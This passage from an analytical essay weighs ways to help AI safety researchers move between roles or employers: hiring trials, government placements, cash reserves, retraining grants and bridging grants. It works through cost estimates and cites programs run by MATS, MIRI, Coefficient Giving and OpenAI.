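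Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a paid program of just under five months that gives fellows mentors from OpenAI and computing power, but no access to the company's internal systems. A fellow who later joins OpenAI will still have to learn those systems. What fellows learn in the program should be nearly as useful to another safety group, so the field may gain more from it than OpenAI saves on hiring.

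Some employers that MATS Research interviewed wanted a four-week trial designed only to help them decide whom to hire. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the employers thought it would let them assess four to five times as many people, though participants would produce less research. Only three such trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so the rest of the gain would have to come from supervising more people at once.

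Trials are also expensive if most candidates fail them. Suppose one new researcher in three turns out to be unsuitable, costing $60,000 each time, and a trial would halve that rate. The trial would save an average of $10,000 per hire. If each four-week trial costs $8,000 in pay and supervision, the employer gains by trying one finalist but loses by trying two, unless the second trial also helps it find a better researcher. Candidates with permanent jobs may be unable to take four weeks off, so trials would favor people between jobs, few of whom are the senior researchers that employers find hardest to replace.

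*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes a paid residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders. Both sides can find out whether they work well together before either commits.

### Placements in government offices

Governance employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy is made. They recommended placing people in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they thought taught far more than a solo policy project. Researchers learn more easily in a placement because they work beside people who already know the job. They also make contacts, which a course cannot provide.

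A placement would also give the nonprofit a low-risk way to test whether a researcher suits governance work. It could send one interpretability researcher to a legislator's office for six months before deciding whether to fill a governance post from within. If the researcher dislikes the work or is bad at it, they can return to a field they left only recently. The nonprofit loses half a year of research, and the office has to train someone who will soon leave, though the office gains technical advice.

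The only evidence is employers' opinions, and MATS interviewed fewer employers about governance than about technical work. Larkin's list also includes a new program in Washington for technical people moving into policy. A record of where its participants work two years later would be better evidence than any now available.

### Cash reserves

Reserves let an organization pay for staffing changes when they make sense instead of when donations arrive, though they don't lower the cost. MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, and one reason it gives is that this lets it hire people and start long projects with more confidence. Before its fundraiser in late 2025, it expected to end the year with $10 million, or 15 months of its planned spending for 2026. The fundraiser extended that to about 20 months, and much larger gifts followed.

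The Italian study offers some indirect evidence that cash matters. Giupponi and Landais found that the subsidy helped firms survive mainly where they had been short of cash before the crisis, apparently because firms with more money could get through the slump without it. A nonprofit with no reserves may similarly have to dismiss researchers it will want again next year.

Covering staff changes alone requires a much smaller reserve than MIRI's. If the nonprofit replaced four researchers and paid each of them $12,000 a month to overlap with their successors for three months, the overlap would cost $144,000, which is less than one month's spending on a budget of $2 million a year. The other 23 months of reserves protect against a loss of income.

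Reserves can pay for a necessary change, but they can also delay it, because an organization with two years of cash can keep doing the wrong work for two more years. They also fit poorly with a short planning horizon. If directors think their work will matter for only two years but always keep two years' spending in the bank, they are planning to hold that money until it is too late to use.

### Grants for people who change field

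Myers, who studied research funders, observed that virtually none of the world's major scientific agencies pay scientists simply to change direction, and he knew of no grant whose aim was for a scientist to refocus their laboratory. Scientists who want to change field must therefore do most of their learning before they can write a convincing proposal, or while they are supposed to be producing results.

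AI safety funders pay for career changes. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* funds individuals for study, unpaid internships and periods of exploration. Its examples include a physicist who spends six months learning interpretability and a professor who takes a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute. Applicants have to explain how the change could lead to useful work, but they don't have to promise a paper.

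One recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to study technical AI safety but took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, which later hired him. A grant for a fixed research project might not have allowed that change. He estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the money. Another recipient, Robi Rahman, used a grant to move from chemical engineering to AI research and now works on MIRI's governance team. The funder chose to describe these successes, so they don't show how often such grants work.

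MIRI once ran its own retraining program, which gave stipends and guidance to programmers who wanted to move into AI safety. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records a $150,000 grant for it in June 2018. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote that MIRI expected each person to need three to six months. An early account by the MIRI employee who ran the program mentions three recipients, all of whom he had met while recruiting for MIRI. Two had finished, and both had reproduced several published machine learning papers. One then found a job in AI safety, and the other took a job in data science but still hoped to move into AI safety later.

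MIRI doesn't seem to have published any final results, and one success out of two is almost no evidence of how often retraining works. But the retraining program shows why a funder might pay for training that an employer would not. MIRI gave up its main research program two and a half years after the grant, but the people it had retrained could still use their skills elsewhere.

All these examples concern people entering the field. An alignment researcher who wants to move into governance could apply to Coefficient Giving, which accepts people already working on AI risk. But it prefers applicants who can't find enough money elsewhere, so someone on a salary may not qualify. Other large grants pay for research projects. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, typically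 gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project. The Alignment Project welcomes proposals from fields such as cryptography and economics, but a cryptographer would still have to propose research rather than a year of learning.

A grant for retraining shifts the cost from the employer to the funder. In the earlier example, a researcher who moved to governance produced 0.6 in the first year instead of 1, and the nonprofit needed three years to make up the difference. If a funder covered 40 percent of the researcher's salary for that year, and the nonprofit could buy equally valuable research with the money it saved, the nonprofit would lose nothing in the first year and gain from the second year on. Such a grant is reasonable if the researcher's new skills will benefit several organizations, and less so if they will benefit only the nonprofit.

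The time spent retraining is harder to shift to someone else. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urges listeners of the 80,000 Hours careers podcast to switch to AI safety now because AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though she acknowledges that there may be more time. If that estimate is right, retraining on a six-month grant would use up a third to a half of the time left, and people should look first for work that uses skills they already have.

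### Bridging grants for teams that leave

A bridging grant would pay a departing team until it finds another employer or raises its own money. The former employer would save little directly, but its directors might act sooner if releasing a team no longer meant putting it out of work. The field would benefit most, because it would keep using the team's skills.

No AI safety funder appears to offer such grants to teams. The closest existing support goes to individuals. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $19,231 for one researcher's technical work in *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research*.

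Suppose a funder gives five departing researchers bridging grants of $12,000 a month for six months, $360,000 in total. If their research in that time is worth half of what the money could have bought elsewhere, the net cost is $180,000. Replacing a researcher who leaves the field might cost 18 months' pay, or $216,000. The grants then break even if they lower each researcher's chance of leaving the field by about 17 percentage points. If replacement costs only three months' pay, they break even only if all five researchers would certainly have left without them and all five stay. The case for bridging grants therefore depends on the same uncertain replacement cost as the case for keeping specialists, and on whether anyone will need their skills again.

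Six months might also be too short. MIRI's former theorists took two years to find a shared employer, and paying five people for that long would cost $1.44 million. A funder willing to spend that much should probably evaluate the team's research as it would any other proposal.

Employers could also come to rely on bridging grants and give less notice or severance pay, much as French firms used subsidies for jobs that were not at risk. A funder could require the former employer to pay for the first two months. This would also show whether the employer thinks the team is worth keeping in the field.

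Money may be less scarce than people who can decide how to spend it. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but that very few advisers can find and assess projects. Coefficient Giving published the post to recruit staff, so it has reason to stress the shortage. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* adds that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want to support.

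A departing team might fill one of these gaps faster than a founder who has to recruit strangers. But some of the post's examples, such as policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft, would not suit a group of mathematical theorists. A team is also easier to help if it can apply before its salaries stop. Coefficient Giving aims to review applications for individual transition grants within about six weeks, so an employer that gives its researchers three months' notice could spare them most of the time without pay, at no cost to a funder.
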